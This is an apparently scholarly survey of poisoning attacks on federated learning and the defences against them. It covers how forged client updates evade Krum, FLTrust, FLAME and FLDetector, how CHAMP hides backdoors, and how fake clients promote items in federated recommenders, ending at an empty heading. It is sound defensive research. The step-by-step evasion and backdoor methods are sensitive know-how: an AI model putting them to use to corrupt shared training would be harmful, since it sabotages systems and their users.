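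Their attacker first works out whether each parameter would increase or decrease in an honest round, and writes this as $s_j=+1$ or $-1$. With $w$ for the global model after an honest round and $w'$ for the model after the attack, the attacker solves

$$\max\ \sum_j s_j\,(w_j-w'_j)$$

where the server's rule produces both models. If a parameter would have risen from 3 to 4 and the attack makes it 2, that parameter adds 2 to the sum. The attack repeats this each round, so that small reversals accumulate.

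To defeat Krum, the attacker needs it to select one malicious model. As Zhang and colleagues describe in *SoK*, the attacker searches for a deviation that Krum still accepts. If none works, the attacker adds more malicious models close to the first, which reduces the first model's total distance to its nearest neighbors.

On MNIST, this attack raised the error rate under Krum from 11% to 75%. Fang and colleagues explain that such a result is consistent with the mathematical guarantees of robust rules. The guarantees describe how fast the error shrinks as clients have more data but don't include constant factors, so an error a hundred times larger can satisfy the same guarantee.

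In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker sees every client's model. Fang and colleagues consider this unrealistic in most federated systems and use it to estimate the worst case. They also study an attacker who knows only the malicious clients' own data and models. An attacker who doesn't know the server's aggregation rule can guess one, and attacks designed for one rule had some effect on others.

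One defence tests each update on a validation set and removes those that increase the model's loss most. It worked well against the trimmed-mean attack but not against the Krum attack.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, use the same kind of constraint for a targeted attack. The attacker chooses a model $\theta^*$ that makes a particular mistake, such as reading a nine as an eight, then looks for malicious updates that solve

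$$\min\ \lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta=\text{Krum(all updates)}$$

Under Krum, the attacker sends the update closest to $\theta^*$ that Krum will select, with no need to exaggerate it as under plain averaging.

This attack succeeded about 90% of the time under Krum. A version with a simplified distance calculation needed 73% less computation and succeeded 87% of the time. A third version, in which the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule, succeeded 76% of the time. The attacker uses each new global model to infer what gets through and adjusts the malicious update accordingly.

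### Staying within the distances between honest updates

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed two attacks that don't require the attacker to know the server's rule. The malicious update is the honest mean $\bar g$ plus a step of length $\gamma$ in a harmful direction $p$, usually away from the honest update. The attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies one of two conditions, which *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) states as follows.

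For Min-Max, the malicious update $g_m=\bar g+\gamma p$ must be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\lVert g_m-g_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert$$

For Min-Sum, the limit applies to the sum of squared distances:

$$\sum_i\lVert g_m-g_i\rVert^2\le\max_i\sum_j\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2$$

The malicious update meets the Min-Sum condition if it is no farther from the mean of the honest updates than the most distant honest update is. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to the honest updates equals a constant plus the number of honest clients times the point's squared distance from that mean.

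In the five-client example, the largest distance between honest updates is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, and the most unusual honest update, D's, is 2.02 from the mean. If the attacker steps straight back from the mean (2, 1.75) towards zero, Min-Max allows a step of 1.28 and Min-Sum a step of 2.02. The malicious updates are (1.03, 0.90) and (0.48, 0.42). (With a different arrangement of honest updates, Min-Max can allow the longer step.)

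Both updates in this example slow training but don't reverse it. They still point the same way as the honest mean, because the honest mean has a length of 2.66 and neither step is that long. *FedReview* (2024) reports that both attacks were ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence. In earlier tests, clients usually sent single gradients or the results of very few training steps. In practice, clients train for longer before sending an update, which probably averages out much of the random variation and makes the updates point in more similar directions.

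The same condition applies to inner-product manipulation, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta introduced. Malicious clients send the honest mean reversed, $-\varepsilon\bar g$, so that the aggregate also points backwards. (Two vectors that point in opposing directions have a negative inner product, which explains the name.) Under plain averaging, the aggregate is

$$\frac{(n-m)-m\varepsilon}{n}\,\bar g$$

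With nine malicious clients out of 25, $\varepsilon$ has to exceed 16/9, or about 1.8, to reverse it.

A rule such as Krum may select even a short reversed update, and then any positive $\varepsilon$ sends training backwards. If each honest update differs from the mean by about $\ell$, the reversed update is at least as close to honest clients as they are to each other when

$$(1+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar g\rVert\le\ell$$

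An attacker can hide malicious updates within the spread of honest ones if the differences between honest clients' updates are larger than what those updates have in common. The attacker also needs a good estimate of the mean honest update, either from seeing the updates or from training on representative data.

### Malicious clients that share nothing

In most of these attacks, malicious clients pool their updates to estimate the honest mean and spread. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) object in *XFED* that this requires constant communication between infected devices, which costs money and might attract attention. In their attack, each malicious client uses only its own data and the global models that the server sends it.

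The client first trains honestly to get an update $\phi$, then sends

$$\phi-\mu\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

which reverses the update if $\mu$ is larger than its length. To choose $\mu$, the client looks at how much each parameter of the global model has changed from one round to the next. It takes the median change plus a multiple of the typical deviation from that median, then calculates the length of the resulting vector.

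Suppose a model's only parameter changed by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.0 over five rounds. The median change is 1.1, and the median deviation from it is 0.2. With a multiple of 4, $\mu$ is 1.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.9. A client whose honest update is 1.2 would then send 1.2 − 1.9 = −0.7. The unusually large change of 3.0 hardly affects the estimate.

These changes only roughly indicate how much honest clients differ in a single round. If one client proposes +5 and another −5, averaging leaves the model unchanged, and the attacker would underestimate the spread. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't recover the largest distance between honest updates, but argue that it shows the size of changes the server accepts.

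Independent clients still have to run the same malicious software, and in most of the tests 20% of clients were malicious. On MNIST, 5% was enough to defeat five defences, but even this is 500 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for forged updates. Mouri and colleagues reject Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that plain averaging is safe enough in practice, but the disagreement is mainly about how many clients an attacker can infect, which Mouri and colleagues' experiments don't address.

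### Accuracy lost under each rule

Mouri and colleagues compared these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Server's rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.5% | 38.9 | 72.2 | 22.1 | 23.6 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4% | 18.8 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 26.1 |
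| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 52.4 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 18.2 | 21.9 |

The attackers didn't have equal knowledge. XFED's clients worked alone, while those in the other four attacks pooled their updates, and Fang's attacker also knew the aggregation rule. XFED did the most damage under plain averaging, but another attack matched or beat it under each of the three robust rules. The claim that XFED outperforms earlier attacks by substantial margins in almost all cases therefore doesn't hold in this comparison.

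Other parts of the published results look unreliable. For both Min-Max and A Little Is Enough, the losses under all four of these rules are identical to two decimal places in two separate experiments. This is very unlikely to happen by chance and suggests a copying error.

Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, ran a harsher test, with nine of 25 clients malicious. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-10:

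| Server's rule | A Little Is Enough | Inner-product manipulation | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 52.3% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| Median | 34.8% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 48.0% | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| Bulyan | 23.7% | 43.8% | 10.1% | 13.2% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. Accuracy without an attack was probably around 60%, since the best defence in the same test kept 59.9% under Min-Sum. Inner-product manipulation used $\varepsilon=10$ here, which gives a large reversed update that is not constrained to avoid detection. Krum and Bulyan, which compare distances, unsurprisingly did best against it.

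Min-Max and Min-Sum did considerable damage in tests by Shome and Eiers and by Mouri and colleagues. But Shome and Eiers's clients send single gradients, and Mouri and colleagues also describe one gradient step per round, conditions *FedReview* considers unrepresentative.

Results also differ on whether plain averaging is the best rule against A Little Is Enough. Averaging did best on CIFAR-10 in tests by Baruch and colleagues and by Shome and Eiers, but it was the worst of the four rules tested by Mouri and colleagues. On Fashion-MNIST, Shome and Eiers measured 55% accuracy with averaging and 89% with Krum under A Little Is Enough. Under Min-Max, however, Krum's accuracy on that dataset fell to 10%, while averaging kept 82%. A rule chosen from results on one attack or dataset could easily perform badly on another.

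### Why heterogeneous data leave more room

As in the 100-client example, all of these limits grow as honest updates differ more from one another. According to the published abstract of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack requires high variance.

Even clients with similar data send different updates because they train on different random samples. Baruch and colleagues suggest that these differences are larger for harder tasks. When all clients shifted their parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10, the harder task. Updates also differ in lasting ways when clients hold different kinds of data. A client with only photographs of cats will keep pulling the model in a different direction from one with only photographs of lorries.

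Malicious updates can be easier to hide when clients' data differ more, yet cause a smaller measured loss of accuracy. On a dataset of shopping records, Mouri and colleagues found that attacks reduced accuracy by fewer percentage points as clients' data became more different, but the model was also less accurate without an attack. If an attack always reduces accuracy to 10%, the loss is 70 points when the model would otherwise reach 80%, but only 40 when it would reach 50%.

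How well a detector recognises malicious updates is a more direct measure. Shome and Eiers propose a defence called CRAFT, in which the server compresses each update, restores it and gives less weight to updates that compression changes in an unusual way. They tested it on clients with increasingly different mixtures of image classes. Under the Min-Max attack, the separation between honest and malicious updates fell from about 7.0 to 4.0, and the malicious clients' share of the total weight rose from 0.28% to 1.21%. Under Min-Sum, the separation fell from 9.2 to 2.9, then rose to 5.1 when the data became still more different. The malicious share stayed below 2% in all these tests, compared with 36% under plain averaging.

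### Making honest updates more alike

Instead of looking for a stricter test, the server can try to make honest updates more similar. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, among others, proposed using momentum for this. Each client sends a running average of its gradients,

$$v_t=\beta v_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t,$$

instead of the latest gradient $g_t$. If the random error in each round is independent, its standard deviation eventually shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta=0.9$, that is 0.23, so an attacker who may deviate by a fixed number of standard deviations has less than a quarter of the previous room.

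Averaging a client's updates over rounds with momentum cancels random errors but not a malicious push in the same direction every round, so the push becomes easier to see. However, lasting differences between honest clients don't cancel either. If random variation has a standard deviation of 0.4 and differences in data have one of 0.3, the combined standard deviation is 0.5. Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ reduces this to 0.31, and no amount of momentum can bring it below 0.3. Clients also have to take part often enough to build up a useful average, which is easier for hospitals than for phones that the server rarely selects.

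Bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed for heterogeneous data, reduces both kinds of difference. The server puts clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group, and applies a robust rule to those averages. If the updates are independent, averaging them in groups of four halves their standard deviation. This particularly suits Krum, which would otherwise base the whole model on one client's data. The group average it selects can deviate only about half as far.

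But each malicious client can contaminate a whole group. Ten malicious clients among 100 could affect ten of the 25 groups, which raises the malicious share from 10% to 40%. Krum's guarantee still holds with ten malicious updates among 25, but larger groups could push the malicious share past its limit. If the server averages everything within two standard deviations, bucketing can increase the damage. In the 100-client example, the hidden attack could move the average by up to 0.4 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.2, instead of 0.1.

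DRACO is a more drastic defence in which several workers repeat the same calculations. Honest workers that use the same data and random choices should send identical results, so the server can compare copies without assuming anything about how an attacker behaves. This is practical in a data centre, where the operator decides who processes which data, but in federated learning clients would have to share data that the system is meant to keep private.

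## Detectors that check direction, parameters and past rounds

A malicious update can have an ordinary length, lie at an ordinary distance from the others and still give itself away. It may point in a direction that honest training would not take, contradict what the same client sent earlier, or match other clients' updates too closely. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, tested attacks against three detectors that look for these signs:

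| Detector | What the server uses | What it calculates | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust (2021) | A small clean dataset of its own | The angle between each client's update and one trained on that dataset | Gives less weight to larger angles, and none at 90° or more |
| FLDetector (2022) | Each client's earlier updates | The gap between the update it predicts and the one it receives | Removes clients with large gaps and retrains without them |
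| FLAME (2022) | All clients' models in the current round | The angles between those models | Groups similar models, drops suspicious groups, then clips the remaining updates and adds noise |

### What each check lets through

If $g_0$ is the update that the FLTrust server computes on its own data, client $i$'s update $g_i$ gets the weight

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i,g_0)\big)$$

The server also rescales all updates to the same length, so a client gains nothing by enlarging its update. If the server's own update is (1, 0), a reversed update of (−1, 0) gets no weight. But an honest update of (1, 1) and a malicious one of (1, −1) are both 45° from the server's, so both get a weight of 0.71, and FLTrust's weights don't separate the harmful deviation from the honest one. The check limits a sideways push but doesn't prevent it. At an angle $\theta$ from the server's update, the weighted sideways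 push is proportional to $\cos\theta\sin\theta$ and is never more than half the common length.

FLTrust also depends on its clean data. Xie and colleagues gave it 200 examples for Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes, an average of two per class. With no attack, its error rate was 21.5%, compared with 8.7% for plain averaging.

FLDetector relies on an honest client's updates changing predictably as the global model changes, because the client trains on the same data every round. A simplified version would predict that each client repeats its last update, then measure the gap between the predicted and actual updates. An honest client that sends 1.0 and then 1.1 has a gap of 0.1, while an attacker that switches from 0.8 to −0.8 has a gap of 1.6. However, an attacker that sends −0.3 every round has no gap, so it looks more regular than the honest client.

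*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with grouping clients. A method that always forms two groups discards honest clients when nobody is attacking, and keeps the attackers in any round where they are the majority. FLAME uses density-based clustering, which doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. But honest clients with unusual data can then end up as scattered outliers, while carefully designed malicious updates form one dense group that looks trustworthy.

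In Xie and colleagues' tests on MNIST, FLTrust and FLAME still did well against seven older attacks. None raised the error rate above 12.6% under FLTrust or 4.3% under FLAME, even though five of the attacks let the attacker see every honest client's update. FLDetector did much worse against the Min-Sum attack, which raised its error rate from 4.7% to 99.7%.

### Why small pushes add up

Xie and colleagues argue that older attacks often fail because their effects cancel out over many rounds. Using MNIST and the trimmed mean, they measured how often the malicious push on a parameter changed sign from one round to the next. Under Fang and colleagues' attack, about 10% of the signs changed per round during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error rate was high. In about the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% changed per round, and the model recovered.

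A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an attack pushes one parameter by 0.1 each round, and honest training undoes 1% of whatever error $x$ has built up:

$$x_{t+1}=0.99\,x_t\pm 0.1$$

If the push always has the same sign, the error grows until the honest correction equals the push. This happens when $0.01x=0.1$, so $x=10$. If the sign sometimes changes, the typical error in the long run is much smaller:

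| Chance that the push changes sign each round | Typical long-run error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 40% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.7 |

A single push of 10 would cause the same error at first, but it is a hundred times larger, which makes it much easier to detect. The error it causes also fades, to 3.7 after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 500. The small, steady push keeps the error at 10 for as long as the attacker takes part.

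Random variation among honest clients hides the small push in any one round, but it partly cancels out over many rounds. If the variation typically moves the parameter by 0.5 per round, it adds up to only about 5 over 100 rounds, while the pushes add up to 10 (ignoring the correction).

### An attack that keeps its direction

The attack that Xie and colleagues built on this idea is called PoisonedFL. The attacker picks a random direction once, a list $s$ containing +1 or −1 for each parameter, and wants the combined updates $g^t$ from all rounds to solve

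$$\max\ \Big\lVert\sum_t g^t\Big\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{sign}\Big(\sum_t g^t\Big)=s$$

The attacker can pick the direction $s$ at random, because moving a trained model far enough in a random direction ruins it. The attacker can't know future updates, so the malicious clients push in direction $s$ every round.

Only the sizes of the changes vary. The attacker estimates how much honest clients change each parameter relative to the others, and scales the whole update in proportion to the global model's latest change. The attacker also checks whether the global model has been moving in direction $s$. If the server is rejecting the malicious updates, only about half the parameters will match $s$ by chance, and the attacker then sends smaller updates.

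These constraints matter against different defences. Without the size limit, the attack did about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping, which restrain an extreme update but still let it push in the same direction. It did much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates. The constant direction is meant to evade FLDetector, which classified every PoisonedFL client as honest on all five datasets.

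Xie and colleagues used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. The attacker didn't know the defence or see any honest updates. These are some of the resulting error rates:

| Detector | Dataset | No attack | Strongest older attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | MNIST | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% |
| FLTrust | CIFAR-10 | 34.8% | 46.5% | 88.8% |
| FLTrust | Purchase | 21.5% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
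| FLAME | MNIST | 2.9% | 4.3% | 88.6% |
| FLAME | CIFAR-10 | 37.5% | 43.3% | 80.1% |
| FLAME | Purchase | 12.3% | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| FLDetector | MNIST | 4.7% | 99.7% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector | CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector | Purchase | 16.7% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

Under FLTrust and FLAME, PoisonedFL did far more damage than older attacks on the image datasets but only slightly more on the Purchase dataset. It had no advantage under FLDetector, because the older attacks already ruined the model.

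The older attacks would probably have looked even weaker if their attackers had known as little. When Xie and colleagues replaced the honest updates used by Min-Max with updates trained on synthetic data, the model's error rate on MNIST under FLTrust fell from 12.6% to 3.7%, almost the same as with no attack.

Measurements on the Purchase dataset support the explanation that the effect accumulates. Multi-Krum accepted only 32% of the malicious updates, yet the model ended up about ten times as far from its starting point as under any older attack. With FLAME, which accepted 44%, it ended up about two and a half times as far. Under each of the six defences measured, at least 95% of the parameters had moved in the attacker's direction. FLTrust gave each malicious client 0.8% of the total weight on average, slightly more than the 0.7% it gave each honest one.

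PoisonedFL also doesn't need honest clients to differ much, since it reduced a CIFAR-10 model to random guessing even when all clients had similar data. With only 60 fake clients, it broke every defence tested except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Those 60 are still a far larger share of clients than the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for forged updates. Xie and colleagues reply that an attacker can simulate devices in software instead of taking over real ones.

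Any operator who tests a ten-class model would notice a 90% error rate, although finding the clients responsible would be harder.

### Detectors designed for PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues also designed three defences tailored to their own attack, PoisonedFL, and two of these try to identify the fake clients. The first counts how often the signs in each client's updates change between rounds. PoisonedFL's clients never change signs, so they were easy to find. The attacker then flipped a small random share of the signs each round. Once this share exceeded about 8%, the detector found no fake clients and the attack still worked.

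With 8% of signs flipped at random each round, about 15% differ between consecutive rounds. If honest clients' signs change much more often than that, a better-calibrated detector might still tell the two groups apart. Xie and colleagues don't report how often honest clients' signs change.

The second detector looks for clients whose updates are unusually close to their nearest neighbours, since PoisonedFL's clients all send the same update. To evade it, the attacker added different random noise to each client's update. Once the noise was slightly larger than the original update, the detector failed, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 remained around 90%. The updates' signs still agreed closely enough across rounds for the effect to accumulate.

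The third defence keeps all the clients and shrinks the model's total movement to a fixed length. This lowered the error rate, but it remained high because the attacker still controlled the direction of movement. The server could instead treat unusually large movement as a sign of attack and return to an earlier model, but none of the three defences does this.

### A change confined to a few parameters

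FLTrust and FLAME reduce each comparison to an angle, and Krum reduces it to a distance. A large change in a few parameters may barely affect either number, as in El Mhamdi and colleagues' example of one altered parameter among a million. Guo and colleagues use this to disguise existing attacks.

One method attacks only the weights along a narrow path through the network, called the pill, which has one neuron in each layer until the last two. The rest of the update copies the average of the updates the malicious clients would have sent if they had trained honestly. The attacker then scales the parts until the update's angle and distance from that average are within the range of those honest updates.

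Based on the published layer sizes, the pill contains about 280 of the roughly 140,000 weights in the network used for Fashion-MNIST, or 0.2%. But the attacker also pushes the connections between the pill and the rest of the network towards zero, so that other neurons don't interfere with it. This changes roughly another tenth of the weights.

Guo and colleagues tested the pill on Fashion-MNIST with 10 of 50 clients malicious and similar data on every client. The Trim and Krum attacks are two versions of Fang and colleagues' attack. Adding the pill changed the error rates as follows.

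| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Multi-Krum | FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Reversed updates | 94.3% → 66.7% | 11.4% → 11.5% | 10.8% → 76.4% | 11.8% → 64.6% |
| Trim | 24.3% → 61.8% | 10.9% → 57.6% | 13.9% → 63.8% | 11.6% → 11.5% |
| Krum | 11.6% → 73.5% | 10.9% → 15.5% | 18.9% → 71.5% | 78.6% → 63.7% |
| Min-Max | 18.3% → 70.2% | 11.0% → 30.3% | 43.1% → 66.8% | 82.5% → 77.8% |

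Multi-Krum failed against all four disguised attacks, while FLTrust fully stopped one and mostly stopped another. The pill slightly weakened the two attacks that FLDetector already missed. FLAME was tested only on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 49% without an attack. Attacks raised it to between 50% and 52% without the pill and to between 54% and 87% with it.

Under plain averaging, which has no defence, the disguise weakened only one of the four attacks, reversing the updates. It cut the error that this attack added from 83 percentage points to 56 with ten malicious clients, and from 86 to 21 with five. The other three attacks became stronger, which suggests that their original versions were poorly suited to plain averaging.

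The comparison favours the disguised attacks because Guo and colleagues tried six ways of choosing and moving the pill and reported the most damaging, whereas the original attacks had no such variants to select from. The pill can also weaken an attack. On MNIST, it reduced the error rate that Min-Max caused under Bulyan from 73% to 27%.

They then used full knowledge of their method to design a defence, DSTrust. It divides the cosine similarity used by FLTrust by the distance between the client's update and the server's, so an update has to do well on both measures. When every client had similar data, DSTrust kept the error rate at 17% or below for three of the disguised attacks, but the error rate reached 63% under the Trim attack.

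Guo and colleagues conclude that DSTrust is insufficient, which is reasonable because an attacker could choose the Trim attack. But DSTrust was a weak test of what a knowledgeable defender can do. The attacker had already adjusted both the angle and the distance, so combining them gave the server little new information. Comparing small groups of parameters might reveal more. LASA makes a similar comparison layer by layer, but Guo and colleagues didn't test it. They consider checking every parameter individually too demanding to be practical.

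### Using the released model as feedback

The server has to send clients the new global model, which can reveal whether the server accepted their last updates. PoisonedFL uses this feedback to adjust the size of its malicious updates. CHAMP, the attack in *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025), uses it to hide a backdoor and doesn't require knowledge of the aggregation rule.

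After each round, the attacker tests how the global model responds to images that contain the backdoor's trigger. A classifier trained on the outputs of clean and poisoned models uses these responses to estimate whether the backdoor has entered the global model. The attacker then adjusts the balance between two terms in the malicious client's loss, one for the backdoor and one for resembling honest updates. The client puts more weight on resemblance if the backdoor seems to be missing, and more on the backdoor if it seems to be present.

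McGaughey and colleagues tested CHAMP on two datasets against nine robust aggregation rules, including coordinate-wise, distance-based and clustering methods. They report an average increase of 47% in the backdoor's success rate, though this average could hide large differences between the rules.

CHAMP adjusts its penalty weight in response to the server's behaviour, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a fixed value. Keeping the aggregation rule secret therefore offers less protection than it seems to. However, a client that keeps changing this weight may send less consistent updates, which might make CHAMP easier for FLDetector to catch than PoisonedFL.

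### Defences from 2026

In CRAFT, the compression-based defence from Shome and Eiers, the server measures each update's compression footprint. This consists of the relative error after compression, the change in direction, the mean squared error, the change in the share of near-zero values, and the reduction in data size.

Suppose a compressor rounds every value to the nearest 0.1. An honest update of (0.42, −0.03, 0.01, 0.19) and a malicious one of (0.23, −0.23, 0.23, −0.23) have the same length, 0.46. Rounding turns two of the honest values into zeros and causes a relative error of 8%. It turns none of the malicious values into zeros and causes a relative error of 13%. CRAFT gives less weight to clients whose footprints are further from the majority's, then takes a weighted median of the updates.

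Shome and Eiers compared CRAFT with six other aggregation rules on three datasets and against six attacks, with nine of 25 clients malicious. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. This consistency helps an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect. However, all clients in these comparisons had similar data, which makes honest footprints more alike.

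The six attacks were standard ones that weren't built to imitate honest footprints, and the stated threat model doesn't assume that attackers know about CRAFT. Shome and Eiers argue that a change too small to alter the footprint is less likely to do much harm. That is plausible for a single round, but PoisonedFL shows that small changes can do great harm if they accumulate.

EnCAgg, the clustering defence from Zhang and colleagues, addresses attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. The server must already know at least two honest clients. EnCAgg uses principal component analysis to reduce each update to two numbers, then groups nearby updates, using the distance between two known honest clients as the threshold. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. These points fill the gap between the group and honest outliers, so that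 a second round of clustering can include the outliers.

Zhang and colleagues report that EnCAgg outperformed the other defences they tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the news dataset MIND, at both low and high shares of malicious clients. They assume that attackers don't know the aggregation method, which excludes attacks designed specifically against EnCAgg. EnCAgg also relies on having a few known honest clients, which is a reasonable assumption for a group of hospitals but less so for anonymous phones.

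Reducing each update to two numbers could also help an attacker, because it keeps only the directions in which updates vary most. Suppose honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in each of two directions and hardly vary in a third. If 20% of clients are malicious and all shift by $\delta$ in the third direction, they create a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × $\delta^2$ in that direction. This exceeds 1 only if $\delta$ is more than 2.5, so the reduction would discard a smaller shift, even one that would be obvious in the original data.

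*Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes a much better-informed attacker, who knows the whole detection method and can see its results. The server runs each client's model on public data and records the activity in the last hidden layer. A classifier trained on a clean model's activity marks each response as normal or abnormal, and the server rejects the client if too many are abnormal. For example, if the classifier marks 4% of the clean model's responses to its training data as abnormal and 6% of its responses to new data, the server tolerates up to 8% from a client. But the paper's eight attacks are generic, such as reversing signs or swapping labels, and none uses the attacker's knowledge to imitate normal activity.

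## Attacks on federated recommender systems

A federated recommender learns people's tastes without collecting their ratings. As in any federated system, an attacker who controls some clients can forge updates. The forged updates can get one item recommended more often, as fake profiles do in a centralized recommender. The operator has no stored profiles to search for fakes, and honest updates differ from one another far more than most robust aggregation rules assume.

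### What the server receives

The server keeps the list of numbers for each item, here called an item vector, while each user's own vector stays on their device. In every round, the client receives the item vectors, compares items the user has chosen with random ones they haven't, and trains the model to score the chosen items higher. In *FedRecAttack* (2022), Rong, Ye and colleagues use a common loss for this:

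$$L_u=-\sum_{(i,j)}\ln\sigma\big(p_u^{\top}q_i-p_u^{\top}q_j\big)$$

Here $i$ is a chosen item, $j$ is a random one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The client updates $p_u$ itself and sends the server only the gradients for the item vectors, one row per item.

With this loss, a client moves an item its user chose towards the user's vector and a random item away from it. In the opening example, Ben's number was +1 and Carla's was −1. If both buy film C, Ben's client pushes the film's number up and Carla's pushes it down, although both users are honest and like the film. Rong and colleagues argue that detectors do poorly on these gradients because users' vectors vary widely and clients may add random noise for privacy.

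Most rows of a client's update are also empty. In the Steam video game dataset, the average user has 31 of 5,134 games. If the client trains on one random other game for each game the user has, it changes about 62 rows, or 1.2% of them. The server can see which rows changed but not which of those games the user has, so it can't calculate features such as RDMA.

Sparse updates also undermine distance checks. Suppose two honest clients have no items in common and each changes 60 rows by a length of 1. The squared distance between their updates is 60 + 60 = 120. A malicious client that changes only the target's row, also by 1, is at a squared distance of 61 from each of them, so Krum would select it over an honest client. It could make that change more than seven times as large and still be no further from the honest clients than they are from each other.

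### Making an obscure item look popular

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, exploit the tendency of recommenders to favour popular items. Their attacker learns from public information, such as sales figures, which items are popular, and trains a classifier to recognise popular items by their vectors. The malicious clients then minimise

$$L_{\text{promote}}+\alpha L_{\text{popular}}+\gamma\,\lVert g-\bar g\rVert$$

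The first term is low when the target scores highly for the malicious users, and the second is low when the classifier classifies the target as popular. The third keeps each forged update $g$ close to $\bar g$, the average of the updates that the malicious clients would have sent if they had trained honestly.

The target was the least popular item in each dataset. The attack put it in every user's top five after about 40 epochs, with 10% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M and 5% on a set of Amazon phone products. The popularity term mainly sped up the attack. Without that term, an attack by 20% of clients still put the target in every user's top five, but took longer.

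To test the distance term, Zhang and colleagues compared the distributions of values in malicious and honest gradients. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was 0.005 with the term and 0.177 without it. But this comparison pools the values for all items. On MovieLens-1M, one abnormal row among 3,705 would hardly change the distribution, even if it differed clearly from other clients' updates to the same film.

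Trimmed mean and Bulyan didn't stop the attack when 20% of clients were malicious. Zhang and colleagues left out Krum because it made the recommender much less accurate.

### Capping the rows and their length

Ten percent of MovieLens-1M is about 600 clients. Rong and colleagues wanted an attack that needed fewer, and wrote its limits as hard constraints:

$$\max\ \text{HR@}K\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{at most }\kappa\text{ non-zero rows per client, each of length at most }C$$

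They set $\kappa$ to 60 because most users in their data had about 30 interactions, and a client adds a random item for each.

The attacker also needs to know roughly what honest users like. Rong and colleagues assume that 1% of interactions, such as likes and comments, are public, and their attack uses these to estimate users' vectors. On MovieLens-100K, this is about one film per user. With no public interactions, the attack failed completely on all three datasets.

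FedRecAttack largely stops raising the target item's score soon after the item enters a user's recommendation list. If the target's score is $x$ below that of the last recommended item, the loss is $x$. Once the target is ahead, $x$ is negative and the loss becomes $e^{x}-1$, whose slope is only 5% of its earlier value when the target is three points ahead. Rong and colleagues credit this with keeping the side effects small. With 10% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M, the target reached the top five for 97% of users. The recommender's accuracy, measured as the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top ten, fell only from 59.4% to 59.0%.

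FedRecAttack reports an accuracy of 43.8% under PipAttack, a loss of more than a quarter, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who developed PipAttack, say that it doesn't harm accuracy. Accuracy was also between 43% and 45% under the three other attacks in the same comparison, at every attack size, even when they didn't get the target item recommended to anyone. The low figures are more likely to come from a different recommender that was less accurate to begin with than from damage by PipAttack. PipAttack was tested on a neural recommender, and FedRecAttack on one that used matrix factorisation.

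The number of malicious clients mattered much more than the number of rows. On MovieLens-100K, these were the results:

| Malicious clients | HR@5 |
|---|---|
| 1% (about 9) | 0.1% |
| 2% (about 19) | 0.4% |
| 3% (about 28) | 69% |
| 5% (about 47) | 94% |

The cap on length may explain the jump. Malicious clients limited to a length of 1 must together outweigh the honest clients that draw the target as a random item and push its score down. The cap on rows did not weaken the attack. HR@5 stayed at 94% to 95% whether each client could change 20 rows or 100, probably because most of the effect came from changing the target's own row.

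### Fake users with no information

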